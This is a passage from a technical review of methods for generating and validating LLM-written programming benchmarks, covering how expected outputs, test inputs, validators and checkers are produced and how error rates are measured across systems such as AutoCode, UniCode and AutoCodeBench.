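UniCode and AutoCode mostly let the model decide how far to move from the seed problem. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controls this more closely. In each round, GPT-4o either changes one problem ("mutation") or combines two ("crossover"). For a mutation, it writes an easier version, an equally difficult one and a harder one. InfoSynth can keep the two that are least similar to the seed problem and to the problems it has already written. Asking only for harder versions is a simple way to raise the difficulty. For instance, a problem about adding the numbers in a list becomes harder if the list can contain other lists, nested to any depth.

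Crossover can produce tasks that make little sense. In one of InfoSynth's examples, the program has to rotate a list by a given number of steps while "ensuring" that no three neighbouring numbers add up to more than a limit. But the number of steps already determines the rotated list, so the program can't control the sums, and the problem statement doesn't specify what to return if a sum exceeds the limit.

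GPT-4o then writes a solution and tests, runs them, and uses earlier failures to revise both until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Problems whose solutions never pass are left out of the benchmark but can still seed the next round. Finally, the model rewrites each statement to cover special cases in the tests, such as whether an empty list should return `None` or −1. The statement then matches the tests, even if the original choice was arbitrary.

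To measure novelty, Garg and colleagues convert each problem statement into a point in space, so that similar texts are close together. If there are n seed problems and m new ones in d dimensions, their estimate is

$$\text{novelty} = d \times \text{average}\,(\ln s_i - \ln t_i) + \ln n - \ln(m-1)$$

Here $s_i$ is the distance from new problem i to its k-th nearest seed problem, $t_i$ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new problems, and the average is over all the new problems. Garg and colleagues usually set k to 4. The score is high when the new problems are far from the seeds compared with their distance from one another. Entropy separately measures how spread out a set of problems is.

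Both measures are based only on the problem statements. Retelling the subsequence problem as a story about a weather station would move it to a different point, even though the solution is the same. A high score is therefore better evidence of new wording than of a new algorithm. Seeking novelty also conflicts with seeking correct answers. Filtering and rewriting made the final sets less novel than the first drafts. Garg and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o having more trouble solving unfamiliar problems.

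### Starting from code and writing the statement last

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, avoid the need to solve a new problem by starting with a solution. Their code comes from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code from GitHub. The model DeepSeek-V3 does most of the writing, and a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, supplies the outputs:

1. The model turns a code snippet into a complete program that runs on its own. It removes unnecessary parts and adds comments, and the sandbox confirms that the program works.
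2. Along with the program, the model writes up to three simple inputs for the sample cases and at least seven for the hidden tests, including unusual cases.
3. The sandbox runs the program on these inputs and records the outputs.
4. The model combines the inputs and outputs into tests, and the sandbox checks that the program passes them.
5. The model reads the program and tests, then writes a problem statement for which the program would be a solution.

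Chou and colleagues noticed that the model often left out essential details, such as the name of the function that the tests call. An omission like this can make correct programs fail, as `get_annotation` did in SWE-bench Verified. They therefore set six requirements. The statement must:

- name the programming language;
- describe the task precisely and without ambiguity;
- give the name of every function and class used in the tests;
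- define the types and ranges of the inputs and outputs;
- include the sample cases as examples of use;
- give no hints about the solution.

The expected outputs come from running the reference solution, so they always match it, but they may be wrong for the problem as described. Suppose the original code finds the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence, but the model writes "non-decreasing" in the statement. For the input 3 1 2 2, the test will expect 2 when the correct answer is 3, so every correct program will fail. A mistaken comment that the model wrote in the code may also end up in the statement. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, looks for conflicts between the statement and the tests.

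The finished benchmark has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages, with 184 to 200 problems in each language and an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Chou and colleagues used the full process for only six languages: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. They had less varied code for the other 14, so they translated spare problems into those languages, for example from Java to Kotlin. The translated problems test whether a model can use a language, but they don't necessarily reflect what people use it for.

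*Code2Bench* (2025) also starts with real code but keeps the original function as the reference solution. It runs each function on hundreds or thousands of random inputs, and a model's program must give the same results. This tests the program much more thoroughly than ten inputs would, but any bug in the original function becomes part of the expected behaviour.

### Cost, distance from the seed and likely errors

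| | Retelling | Changing or joining problems | Starting from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the source | Solution and tests | Topic and some conditions | Code, usually after editing |
| Written by the model | Story | Statement, solution and usually tests | Test inputs and statement |
| Distance from the source | Different text, same solution | Anything from one new condition to a new algorithm | New statement, similar code |
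| Most likely error | The story changes the task | The solution is wrong or the tests are weak | The statement doesn't match the code |

Retelling an existing problem takes little work. Once DyCodeEval has its pool of settings, each attempt takes about four requests to a model and requires no new programs. Changing the task takes more work because each problem needs a new solution and usually new tests, and many candidates fail. AlgoBench discarded half of its candidates, and people labelled the algorithm and running time of all 300 seed problems by hand. InfoSynth took 13 to 27 hours of human work for each initial set of about 1,000 problems. AutoCodeBench needed no human labelling, but its builders had to set up a sandbox that could run 20 languages.

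Changing a problem's solution can produce a new problem that is very different from the original. *BenchEvolver* (2026) starts with a LiveCodeBench problem and has a model rewrite the reference solution so that the old method no longer works. The model then writes a matching statement and tests, and running the new solution produces the sample outputs. Six programming experts reviewed 100 groups of problems made this way. In nearly 96% of the groups, the new problems needed at least one type of algorithm or data structure that the original didn't.

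Language models can also write problems without a seed problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose developers generated practice problems from ideas in computer science papers and from a list of 1,000 algorithms. They used these problems for training, but the same approach could work for a benchmark. Without a seed, the model writing the problems has more freedom but no existing solution or tests to rely on.

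BenchEvolver's experiments also suggest that writing the solution first prevents errors. With GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid, compared with 79.3% when the model wrote the statement first. BenchEvolver produced at least one accepted problem from 45 of 65 seeds, while the statement-first version did so from 29.

Writing the solution first may not explain the whole difference. BenchEvolver also gives the model a record of earlier attempts, and without this record the share of valid problems fell to 86.2%. If the statement-first version also lacked this record, writing the solution first accounts for only about 7 of the 18 points. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether the problems were valid, so any errors it missed would make all three percentages too high.

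## Where do the correct answers come from when nobody has solved the problem?

When a benchmark builder collects a contest problem, its writers have already solved it and thousands of participants have had a chance to report errors in the expected outputs. Nobody has yet solved or checked a problem that a language model has just written. Its expected outputs have to come from programs, usually also written by a model, and any of these programs may be wrong.

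### Running the reference solution

The simplest way to get answers is to run the reference solution, as Chou and colleagues do for AutoCodeBench. This is safer than asking a model to write the outputs directly, because a model can make a mistake in a long calculation.

Running the program again on the finished tests can catch outputs that the model copied wrongly, or a program that gives different results each time. But this check compares the program with itself, so it can't catch a mismatch between the code and the problem statement.

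### Comparing it with a brute-force solution

To check the answers independently, a builder needs a second program that computes them by a different method. A brute-force solution is a good choice because it can follow the problem statement almost word for word, with no clever step to get wrong. For the subsequence problem, it tries every subsequence. In AutoCode, Zhou and colleagues initially treat the brute-force output as correct.

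The reference solution and the brute-force solution must agree on a thorough set of small inputs. On larger inputs, the brute-force solution may run out of time, and the reference solution's output is then accepted as correct without a comparison.

How small the inputs must be depends on the problem. Zheng and colleagues assume that a computer performs 100 million steps a second and give a brute-force solution 50 seconds, which allows five billion steps. If the number of steps grows with the square of the list's length, the solution can handle about 70,000 numbers. A solution that tries every subsequence can handle only about 32, because a list of 32 numbers has more than four billion subsequences.

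Some errors appear only beyond that size. For example, one variant asks how many longest non-decreasing subsequences a list has. In the list 2 1 4 3 6 5, a longest subsequence takes one number from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. With 63 such pairs, the count is 2^63, which is one more than the largest signed 64-bit integer. A Java program that stores the count in this type prints a negative number. The list has only 126 numbers, but the brute-force solution would have to try 2^126 subsequences, so the comparison never exposes the error.

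The check still removes many mistakes. In AutoCode, it filtered out 27% of problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. Zhou and colleagues' phrase for what it removed, "27% of error-prone problems", leaves some doubt about what the 27% is a share of. If it meant 27% of the problems with wrong reference solutions, the filter would remove about 4 of the 14 in every 100. That would leave 86 correct solutions among 96, or just under 90%. The reported 94% fits only if the filter removed 27% of *all* problems:

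| Per 100 problems | Before the filter | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference solution | 86 | 17 | 69 |
| Wrong reference solution | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 27 | 73 |

The filter therefore caught about 10 of the 14 wrong reference solutions, but it also threw out about 17 problems whose reference solutions were correct. The brute-force solution was probably at fault in those cases, although a bad test input or a faulty checker could also cause a disagreement. Losing good problems matters little if the model can write more, but the filter may leave the benchmark simpler than the first drafts were, because a model is more likely to get the brute-force solution wrong when the problem is complicated.

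About 4 of the remaining 73 reference solutions are wrong. Some of these errors may affect only large inputs. Others may be in both programs, since the same model writes both. If the model misreads the problem statement the same way each time, the programs' outputs match on every input and the problem passes.

### Letting several programs vote

For large inputs, UniCode adds a vote. Models write several fast solutions to the same problem, called *solvers*, and Zheng and colleagues use them to set the answers in three stages:

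1. **Brute-force filter.** A model writes several brute-force solutions, and their consensus gives the answers for small inputs. A solver stays in the pool only if it gets all of these right.
2. **Majority vote.** The remaining solvers run on the large inputs. If more than half of them print the same output, it becomes the expected answer.
3. **Model decision.** If no output has a majority, a strong reasoning model such as o4-mini compares the two most common ones. If it can't clearly choose between them, the builders discard the input.

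Suppose models write five solvers for the counting problem, and one solver requires strictly increasing numbers. On 3 1 2 2, it prints 2, because the subsequence 1 2 can end with either 2. The correct count is 1, so the brute-force filter removes this solver. On the list of 126 numbers, two of the remaining four solvers print the same negative number and two print the correct count. A model then has to choose between the two answers, and a negative count is an obvious mistake. But if three of the four print the negative number, the majority vote accepts it and no model reviews it.

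Zheng and colleagues tested the stages on 80 existing problems, using an average of 200 programs per problem, each already known to be right or wrong. They made 50 tests for each problem and counted how many of the correct programs passed them all.

| How the answers were set | Test inputs | Correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force solutions only | Small, random | 91.9% |
| Vote among all solvers | All types | 86.7% |
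| Vote among solvers that passed the brute-force filter | All types | 93.8% |
| All three stages | All types | 94.5% |

They call this measure "correctness", but it is 100% minus the false-reject rate, not the share of expected outputs that are right. The difference is large because one wrong output is enough to fail a correct program. If 99.9% of the outputs were right and the mistakes fell at random, about 5% of correct programs would fail at least one of the 50 tests.

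The brute-force filter cut the false-reject rate the most, from 13.3% to 6.2%. The model's decisions lowered it further to 5.5%, but that 0.7-point drop is about half a problem out of 80, so it could easily be chance.

About 8% of correct programs failed even when the answers came only from brute-force solutions. Invalid inputs or problems with several right answers may have caused some of these failures. If not, brute-force solutions are wrong more often than you would expect from such simple programs, which would also explain why AutoCode lost so many good problems.

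Existing problems are also an easier test of voting than new ones, because people have already cleared up many of their statements and the models may have seen the solutions in training. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used voting to label problems it generated for training models. On TACO, a collection of existing problems, a vote among eight solutions gave the right output 94.7% of the time. People checked 150 of the new problems and found that voting was right 87.3% of the time.

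Flawed problem statements may account for most of the errors on the new problems. The reviewers judged that 15 of the 150 problems (10%) were not well defined, and voting can't find the right answer if the statement doesn't determine one. If all 15 count as errors, the vote was wrong on only about 4 of the other 135.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5 attempt the problems, and they dropped the roughly 37% that it never solved, judging by the voted answers. This removes many broken problems, along with any that are too hard for GPT-5. That may be acceptable for training data, but a benchmark needs problems that strong models can't yet solve. Zhou and colleagues found that about 4% of AutoCode's problems were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them. The same filter, run with that model, would have removed them.

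### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Voting helps only if the solvers make different mistakes. Suppose three solvers are each wrong on 10% of inputs. A wrong answer can win only if at least two of them are wrong at once. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of this is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The vote is therefore wrong at most 2.8% of the time. The true figure is lower, because two wrong solvers also have to print the *same* wrong output. If all three solvers make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single solver.

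| How the solvers' mistakes are related | Most often wrong, three solvers | Most often wrong, five solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half common to all solvers, the rest independent | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| All common to all solvers | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, every solver fails on the same 5% of inputs, so adding solvers cannot bring the error below 5%. A vote can even do worse than a single solver. If each pair of the three solvers is wrong together on a separate 5% of inputs, while the third solver is right, then each solver is wrong 10% of the time but the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

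In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are models that can run and revise their own code. They took 48 programs that had passed 200 random tests and ran them on a million more inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

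The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through the points has a radius of 13. The two circles are the same for many triangles, so a program with this mistake can pass many random tests.

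Using different agents didn't prevent shared mistakes. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and outvoting it explains most of the improvement. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that the majority shares.

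Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 contest-style problems and 12 models, most of them small or medium-sized. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and the share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed inputs. Builders most need voting on large inputs, because a brute-force solution often can't check them, but voting is least dependable there.

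The calculation assumes that all tests of the same type are equally hard, so some of the overlap may only mean that certain tests are difficult for everyone. Either way, a vote will pick the wrong answer if most solvers give the same wrong answer on a test.

Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The figure was 27% when all three programs came from one model and 44% when they came from at least two. Varying the prompt to the same model made little difference. A builder therefore gains more from a second model than from another prompt, but adding weaker models reduces reliability. No combination that Nogueira and colleagues tried was more reliable than the best single model.

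### Asking a model to review the problem

Programs can agree with each other and still solve a different problem from the one in the statement. DeepSeek-R1, the critic that looks for such conflicts in AutoCodeBench, compares each statement with its tests on seven points:

- whether the function and class names match;
- whether any test depends on chance or gives results that nobody can reproduce;
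- whether the tests check what the problem asks for;
- whether they allow for rounding where necessary;
- whether they handle program errors in a way that makes the test meaningless;
- whether they require anything that the statement doesn't mention;
- whether they are thorough enough.

The critic has to assume that the statement is completely correct, so it has a fixed standard for judging the tests but doesn't look for contradictions within the statement. None of the seven points requires it to solve the problem, and its prompt contains the statement and the tests but not the reference solution. A careful model may notice that the answer for 3 1 2 2 should be 3 instead of 2, but to check the answer for a list of 200,000 numbers, it would have to write and run a program.

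Chou and colleagues found that five models' average scores on a sample of problems rose by 4.9 to 7.5 points after the critic's filtering. Removing problems with impossible tests would raise scores, but so would removing hard problems by mistake. When people later checked finished problems, they still found tests that used names missing from the statement, although matching names is the first item on the critic's list.

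Adding a second critic may not help much, because models can share opinions as well as mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared ratings of problem quality, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Human experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with one another, and GPT-4o's had 0.72 with o3's, but o3's had only 0.07 with the experts'. These ratings measure how good a problem is, not whether its answers are right, so they don't show how well a critic finds errors. They show that agreement between two models can be a poor substitute for an expert's opinion.

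### Proving that a program is correct

A builder could also write a *formal specification*, a logical description of what counts as a correct output. Software can then check a proof that a program meets the specification for every allowed input, however large. For the subsequence problem, the specification could require that the list has a non-decreasing subsequence of the printed length and none longer. If the proof also covers the limits of 64-bit integers, it can rule out errors like the negative count, which neither a brute-force solution nor a vote reliably catches.

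But the specification itself can be wrong. If it left out "and none that is longer", a program that always prints 1 would meet it. If it said "increasing" instead of "non-decreasing", the strict program could be proved correct.

If a model writes the specification, the specification can share the program's mistakes. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a case in which a model-written condition repeated a wrong program's flawed logic. It also points out that one incomplete specification can accept many wrong programs, so a program that meets a model-written specification may well be wrong. AutoCode, UniCode and AutoCodeBench get their answers by running programs and don't prove them correct. Even with a proof, someone would have to check that the specification matches the problem statement, but a short specification may be easier to check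 than a long program.

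## How are test inputs made, and do the tests catch wrong programs?

Even with the right expected output, a test catches a wrong program only if its input exposes the mistake. To produce such inputs and judge the results, AutoCode has a model write four kinds of helper program: validators, generators, checkers and interactors. Zhou and colleagues compared its tests with four existing sets of tests on the same human-written programs. Across the five sets, 3.7% to 12.1% of wrong programs passed and 14.1% to 46.3% of correct programs failed, so every set was more likely to fail a correct program than to pass a wrong one.

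### Keeping invalid inputs out

AutoCode starts with the validator because every later step depends on it. The model writes and labels 40 inputs, 10 that are valid and 30 that narrowly break a rule. It then writes three validators, and AutoCode keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.

In one example problem, the solver must find two perpendicular line segments, each at least K long, between whole-number points in a rectangle, and the statement guarantees that an answer exists. In a 4 by 4 square, K = 5 is valid because the diagonals are about 5.7 long, but K = 6 is not. A validator that checked only the stated ranges would accept both, because K can be anything from 1 to 1414.

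The weakness of this method is that one model writes both the validators and the labels. If the model overlooks a rule, it probably won't write an input that breaks that rule, and all three validators can get a perfect score without checking it.

In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) test a validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which should all pass. This reveals a validator that is too strict but not one that ignores a rule, which they say they cannot find automatically. AutoCode's 30 near-valid inputs are meant to find validators of that second kind. Wang and colleagues also use the validator to repair the generator. If a generated input breaks a rule, the model receives the error message, revises the generator and tries again.

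Some rules take too long to check. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem whose input is a list of sums calculated from a hidden ordering of the numbers 1 to n. The validator would have to solve the problem to confirm that such an ordering exists, so it skips that rule. Instead, the generator starts from an ordering and calculates the sums, so the rule holds automatically. *VeriContest* (2026) goes further and requires a formal proof that each generator produces only valid inputs, based on rules that experts have checked.

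### Choosing inputs that expose mistakes

A model can write a short input directly, as in TACO, but it can't reliably write out a list of 200,000 numbers. Most newer systems therefore have the model write a generator, a program that produces inputs. The simplest generator picks numbers at random.

Random numbers would almost never expose the strict program from the subsequence example, which goes wrong only when a list contains repeated values. If a generator draws n values from m possibilities, the chance of any repeat is about

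$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

as long as the result is small. For 100 values between 1 and a billion, this is 4,950 divided by a billion, or about 5 in a million. Longer lists hardly help. A list of 200,000 such values has about 20 repeated pairs, but its longest non-decreasing subsequence contains only about 900 of the numbers, so the repeats almost never affect the answer. The strict program would pass thousands of these tests.

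AutoCode uses three generators to cover different kinds of mistake:

- **Exhaustive small inputs.** This generator lists every possible small case. There are 27 lists of three numbers between 1 and 3, and the strict program gives the wrong answer on 15 of them. Many contest problems allow several cases in one input, so all 27 can fit in a single test.
- **Random and extreme inputs.** These include the largest allowed lists and values, which can expose number overflows like the negative count in the previous section. The generator also targets common shortcuts, such as always taking the best-looking next step.
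- **Slow-program traps.** These inputs have a structure that makes an inefficient method as slow as possible.

He and colleagues illustrate the need for traps with a problem about a tree, a network in which every point has one path to the root. The task is to add up the lengths of all these paths, and a simple program walks along each one separately. A large random tree would not catch this program, because with 200,000 points a typical path has about 12 steps and the program needs only a few million steps in total. If the points form a single chain, it needs about 20 billion and runs out of time.

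AutoCode then discards any input that the validator rejects, removes duplicates and picks a balanced selection of sizes and structures.

If a problem has only a few possible answers and almost every random input has the answer "No", a program that always prints "No" will pass. For such problems, He and colleagues have the model write a separate input generator for each type of answer. They also have it describe some flawed solutions and write generators for inputs that would make those solutions fail.

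UniCode's results suggest that this variety helps. Zheng and colleagues found that a method using only random inputs rejected 80.2% of wrong programs, while a similar method with random, adversarial and small tricky inputs rejected 85.2%. The share of correct programs that passed hardly changed. On UniCode's own problems, removing the 10 tricky inputs from each set of 50 would have raised the score of o4-mini at its high setting by 10.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for removing the 20 random ones. Some of that difference could be due to tricky tests with wrong expected outputs, which would also lower the score.

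Zhou and colleagues removed AutoCode's generators one at a time and found only small effects. The false-accept rate rose from 1.3% to 1.7% without the exhaustive inputs, to 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and to 1.4% without the traps. Each figure has a margin of 0.2 points, so the last change could be chance. The generators probably overlap, since a very large input can catch many slow programs even if the input has no special structure.

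A model writing tests on its own still has trouble catching slow programs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1's tests exposed 42.0% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that exceeded the time limit.

### Judging the outputs

A problem with several right answers also needs a checker, as when the subsequence problem asks for the subsequence itself. For the list 2 1 3, the checker must accept 2 3 and 1 3. It must reject 1 2, because 1 doesn't come before 2 in the list, and 3 alone, because it is too short. The checker needs the input to check the order and the reference solution's output to check the length.

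AutoCode chooses checkers much as it chooses validators. The model writes 40 cases, each with a valid input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference output and the expected verdict. It then writes three checkers, and AutoCode keeps the one that gives the most correct verdicts. *CodeHacker* (2026) instead improves a single checker over several rounds in which the model tries to break it.

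Interactive problems need an *interactor*, a program that exchanges messages with the solution while the solution runs. In a guessing game, for example, the interactor stores a secret number and replies "higher" or "lower" to each guess. Wang and colleagues left such problems out of their collection.

AutoCode has the model write three interactors, then tests them on the reference solution and on faulty versions of it called *mutants*. The model makes each mutant with a small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or removing a check. AutoCode prefers an interactor that accepts the original solution and, among those, picks the one that rejects the most mutants.

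One mutant comes from a problem where the solution must find a hidden tree by sending queries. The original program compares the labels of two groups of points, while the mutant compares a point's number with a group label. The mutant behaves correctly on the sample case, so an interactor that used only simple trees would accept it.

This method checks for false rejections using only one correct program, the reference solution, so it can still select an interactor that rejects a valid but unusual strategy.

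Choosing the best of three candidates made little measurable difference when GPT-5 wrote the programs. Without this selection, the false-reject rate rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for validators and to 1.4% for checkers, which is within the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues say the selection helps weaker models more. Improving the prompts had a clearer effect. Without those improvements, the rate was 2.9%.

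### How often do the tests give the wrong verdict?

For their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues used 7,538 problems that appear in all four existing collections. They took 26 human submissions for each problem, half of them correct, or 195,988 in total. OpenAI's o3 wrote AutoCode's tests.

| Tests | Agreement with official verdicts | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
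| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

HardTests is the collection He and colleagues built with HARDTESTGEN. Among the four older sets, those that reject fewer correct programs accept more wrong ones. AutoCode has the lowest rates of both errors, but it still rejects about one correct program in seven.

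### Why do so many correct programs fail?

Invalid inputs are one major cause. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. These tests had been made by altering existing inputs, which can easily break a problem's rules. For example, a problem might list tasks, specify which must come before others, and ask for an order that works. Adding one more requirement at random can create a loop, so that no order works. A correct program may then crash or print something meaningless, and the expected output is meaningless too.

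In the same problem, ten tasks with no ordering requirements can go in any of 3,628,800 orders, all of them correct. Without a checker, the judge accepts only the order that the reference solution printed.

These faults can make a problem practically unsolvable. Wang and colleagues examined 10,166 CodeContests problems with at least ten correct and ten wrong programs each. For more than 4,000 of them, the tests failed at least 90% of the correct programs. Even if the tests for all the other problems were perfect, the average false-reject rate would be at least 35%. These faulty tests also make the false-accept rate for CodeContests look better than it should, because they fail almost every program, including the wrong ones.

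Correcting the helper programs by hand can remove most of these errors. *AetherCode* used Wang and colleagues' system to generate tests, but had people review and correct every validator and review the checkers. Every correct program in its collection then passed.

### Why do different studies get such different results?

Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoCode on 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones, and found 98.7% agreement with the official verdicts. Both error rates were close to 1%. The paper's abstract compares this result, rounded to 99%, with less than 81% for older methods, but the 81% figure comes from a set of 7,538 older problems. On that set, AutoCode reached 91.1% and HardTests 81.0%.

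Several things changed between the two tests. GPT-5 wrote the tests for the recent problems instead of o3, and language models wrote the submissions instead of people. Only 25% of the submissions were correct, compared with half in the larger test. With p, a and r again standing for the share of correct programs and the false-accept and false-reject rates,

$$\text{agreement} = p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-a)$$

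AutoCode's error rates on the older problems would give 93.7% agreement if only a quarter of the programs were correct. The difference in the share of correct programs therefore accounts for about 2.6 of the 7.6 points between the two results. The rest could come from the stronger model, cleaner recent problems, or model-written programs having mistakes that are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the older methods on the recent problems, so how AutoCode compares with them there is unknown.

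Zhou and colleagues used 33 submissions per problem. Although 98.7% of the verdicts matched the official ones, 14.4% of the problems had at least one verdict that differed.

HardTests did much better in He and colleagues' own evaluation, which used ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems.

| Tests | False-reject rate in Zhou and colleagues' comparison | False-reject rate in He and colleagues' comparison |
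|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 13.7% |
| TACO | 26.9% | 19.2% |
| HardTests | 25.8% | 7.0% |

The studies even disagree about whether TACO or CodeContests fails more correct programs. The choice of problems may explain part of this. He et al. also gave four difficulty levels equal weight in their average, so each problem counted for more at levels with fewer problems. Checkers could also matter. About a quarter of the problems in HardTests need one of these special programs to compare outputs, and without them the tests would reject far more correct programs.

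The HardTests paper also reports *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct. On human submissions, HardTests averaged 79.1%, below TACO's 81.5%. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, HardTests led by 79.2% to 61.0%. The paper attributes HardTests' larger advantage on model-written programs to slow solutions. Programs that exceeded the time limit made up 30.0% of the three tested models' wrong programs but only 14.9% of people's, and HardTests has more large inputs to catch them.

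Precision also depends on what share of the programs are correct. With a false-accept rate of 4% and a false-reject rate of 10%, precision is 96% if half the programs are correct but only 54% if one in twenty is. Low precision on hard problems can therefore mean that the model rarely solves them, even if the tests are fairly good.

Each team's comparison puts its own tests first overall. Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests+ only with the original CodeContests. They found that CodeContests+ had nearly twice as many problems whose tests passed at least 90% of correct programs and failed at least 90% of wrong ones. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, CodeContests+ came fourth out of five. A team's own tests can come first without any bad faith, because teams naturally develop their systems on problems and programs like the ones they later use for evaluation. So the published error rates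 are better evidence that faulty tests are common than of exactly how much better one system is than another.

### Do more tests help?

Adding tests gives a wrong program more chances to fail. If some of the tests are faulty, it does the same for correct programs. Zheng and colleagues measured this trade-off when choosing the number of tests for UniCode:

| Number of tests per problem | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that failed |
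|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | 97.9% | 77.0% |
| 50, the number they chose | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| Largest set | 91.7% | 90.0% |

The largest test set has a false-accept rate 13.0 points lower than the smallest set, but a false-reject rate 6.2 points higher. Which set makes fewer mistakes overall depends on the share of programs that are correct. If half are correct, the smallest set gives the wrong verdict on 12.6% of programs and the largest on 9.2%. If 80% are correct, the smallest set is wrong on 6.3% and the largest on 8.6%. The two error rates are equal when about 68% of the programs are correct. A large test set may therefore be better than a small one for testing a weak model but worse for testing a strong model, whose programs are mostly correct.

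The trade-off comes from errors in the tests, not from their number. If every input is valid, every expected output is right and the time limit is generous enough, a correct program passes any number of tests. Zheng and colleagues had to use model-written programs to produce the expected outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues used solutions already known to be correct. As Wang and colleagues increased their average from 25 to 98 tests per problem, the number of problems on which both rates were at least 90% kept rising. It therefore makes sense to fix the validator, checker and expected outputs before adding more tests.

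### Learning from real mistakes

Codeforces hacks are an existing source of inputs that break plausible programs. Hort and Moonen's collection contains 288,617 of them for 5,578 problems. People also write invalid inputs, and Codeforces rejected about 15% of all hacking attempts because the input broke the problem's rules.

The collection is weaker on large inputs. Hort and Moonen had to leave out 104,765 successful hacks because Codeforces shortens long inputs in the data it provides. Many of these were probably meant to make slow programs run out of time, which usually takes a very large input. The remaining hacks mostly target particular mistakes in particular programs, so even a problem with many hacks may lack tests for other mistakes. Newly generated problems have no hacks.

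The error rates above are also harder to interpret because official tests accept some wrong programs. Hort and Moonen describe an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, who ran extra random tests on accepted programs for 939 AtCoder problems and found wrong programs for 43.1% of the problems. Researchers usually treat the official verdict as correct when they measure generated tests, so a generated test that catches a mistake the official tests missed is counted as a false reject. Some of the measured errors may therefore be correct rejections.

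AetherCode combines generated tests with tests written by experts. Its 456 problems come from major contests, and its builders collected more than 30,000 human-written solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong for each problem. The generated tests rejected 89.9% of the wrong programs. The builders then recruited 67 experienced competitive programmers, who wrote tests aimed at the remaining wrong programs until all of these failed.

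The experts worked towards the 100% as a target, so it doesn't estimate how well the tests would do on new programs. Suppose the builders had set aside 20 wrong programs for one problem, and the finished tests had rejected them all. The tests could still plausibly accept as many as 14% of wrong programs, since tests with that error rate would reject all 20 about 5% of the time.

AetherCode acknowledges this limit, especially for problems with fewer than 50 wrong solutions, so a smaller team reviewed all the tests. Each member had won at least three gold medals in the International Collegiate Programming Contest and had at least two years' experience setting problems. The reviewers added missing cases and wrote new programs that were wrong or slow to see whether the tests caught them.

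For newly generated problems, a model can write the incorrect programs needed to check the tests. *VeriContest* has a model write five plausible but flawed solutions to each problem and keeps those that pass some of the tests but not all. It uses the outputs of such programs to test formal specifications, but the same approach could be used to look for weak tests. Programs that pass every test would then need checking instead of being discarded, because they are either correct or wrong in a way the tests miss.

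## How many benchmark problems turn out to be broken, and in what ways?

Even thorough tests are unfair if they check for something the problem statement doesn't mention. A *broken problem* is one whose statement, tests and reference solution don't agree, or one that nobody can solve as stated. Reviewers have judged from 2% to more than 30% of a benchmark's problems broken. The figures vary partly because reviewers counted different things as faults and looked at different problems.

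### Human reviews of model-written problems

Chou and colleagues report that six annotators reviewed AutoCodeBench problems in six programming languages and judged 87.6% of them valid. For UniCode, Zheng and colleagues had five experts review a sample of 113 problems in a blinded study. The experts judged 111 of them (98.2%) valid and agreed with one another 92.3% of the time. With only two invalid problems in the sample, the true share of invalid problems in UniCode could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%.

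If the 12.4% rate of invalid problems held across all 20 languages, about 490 of AutoCodeBench's 3,920 problems would be invalid. But the review left out the 14 languages whose problems a model had translated from another language, and translation could have added faults or exposed existing ones.

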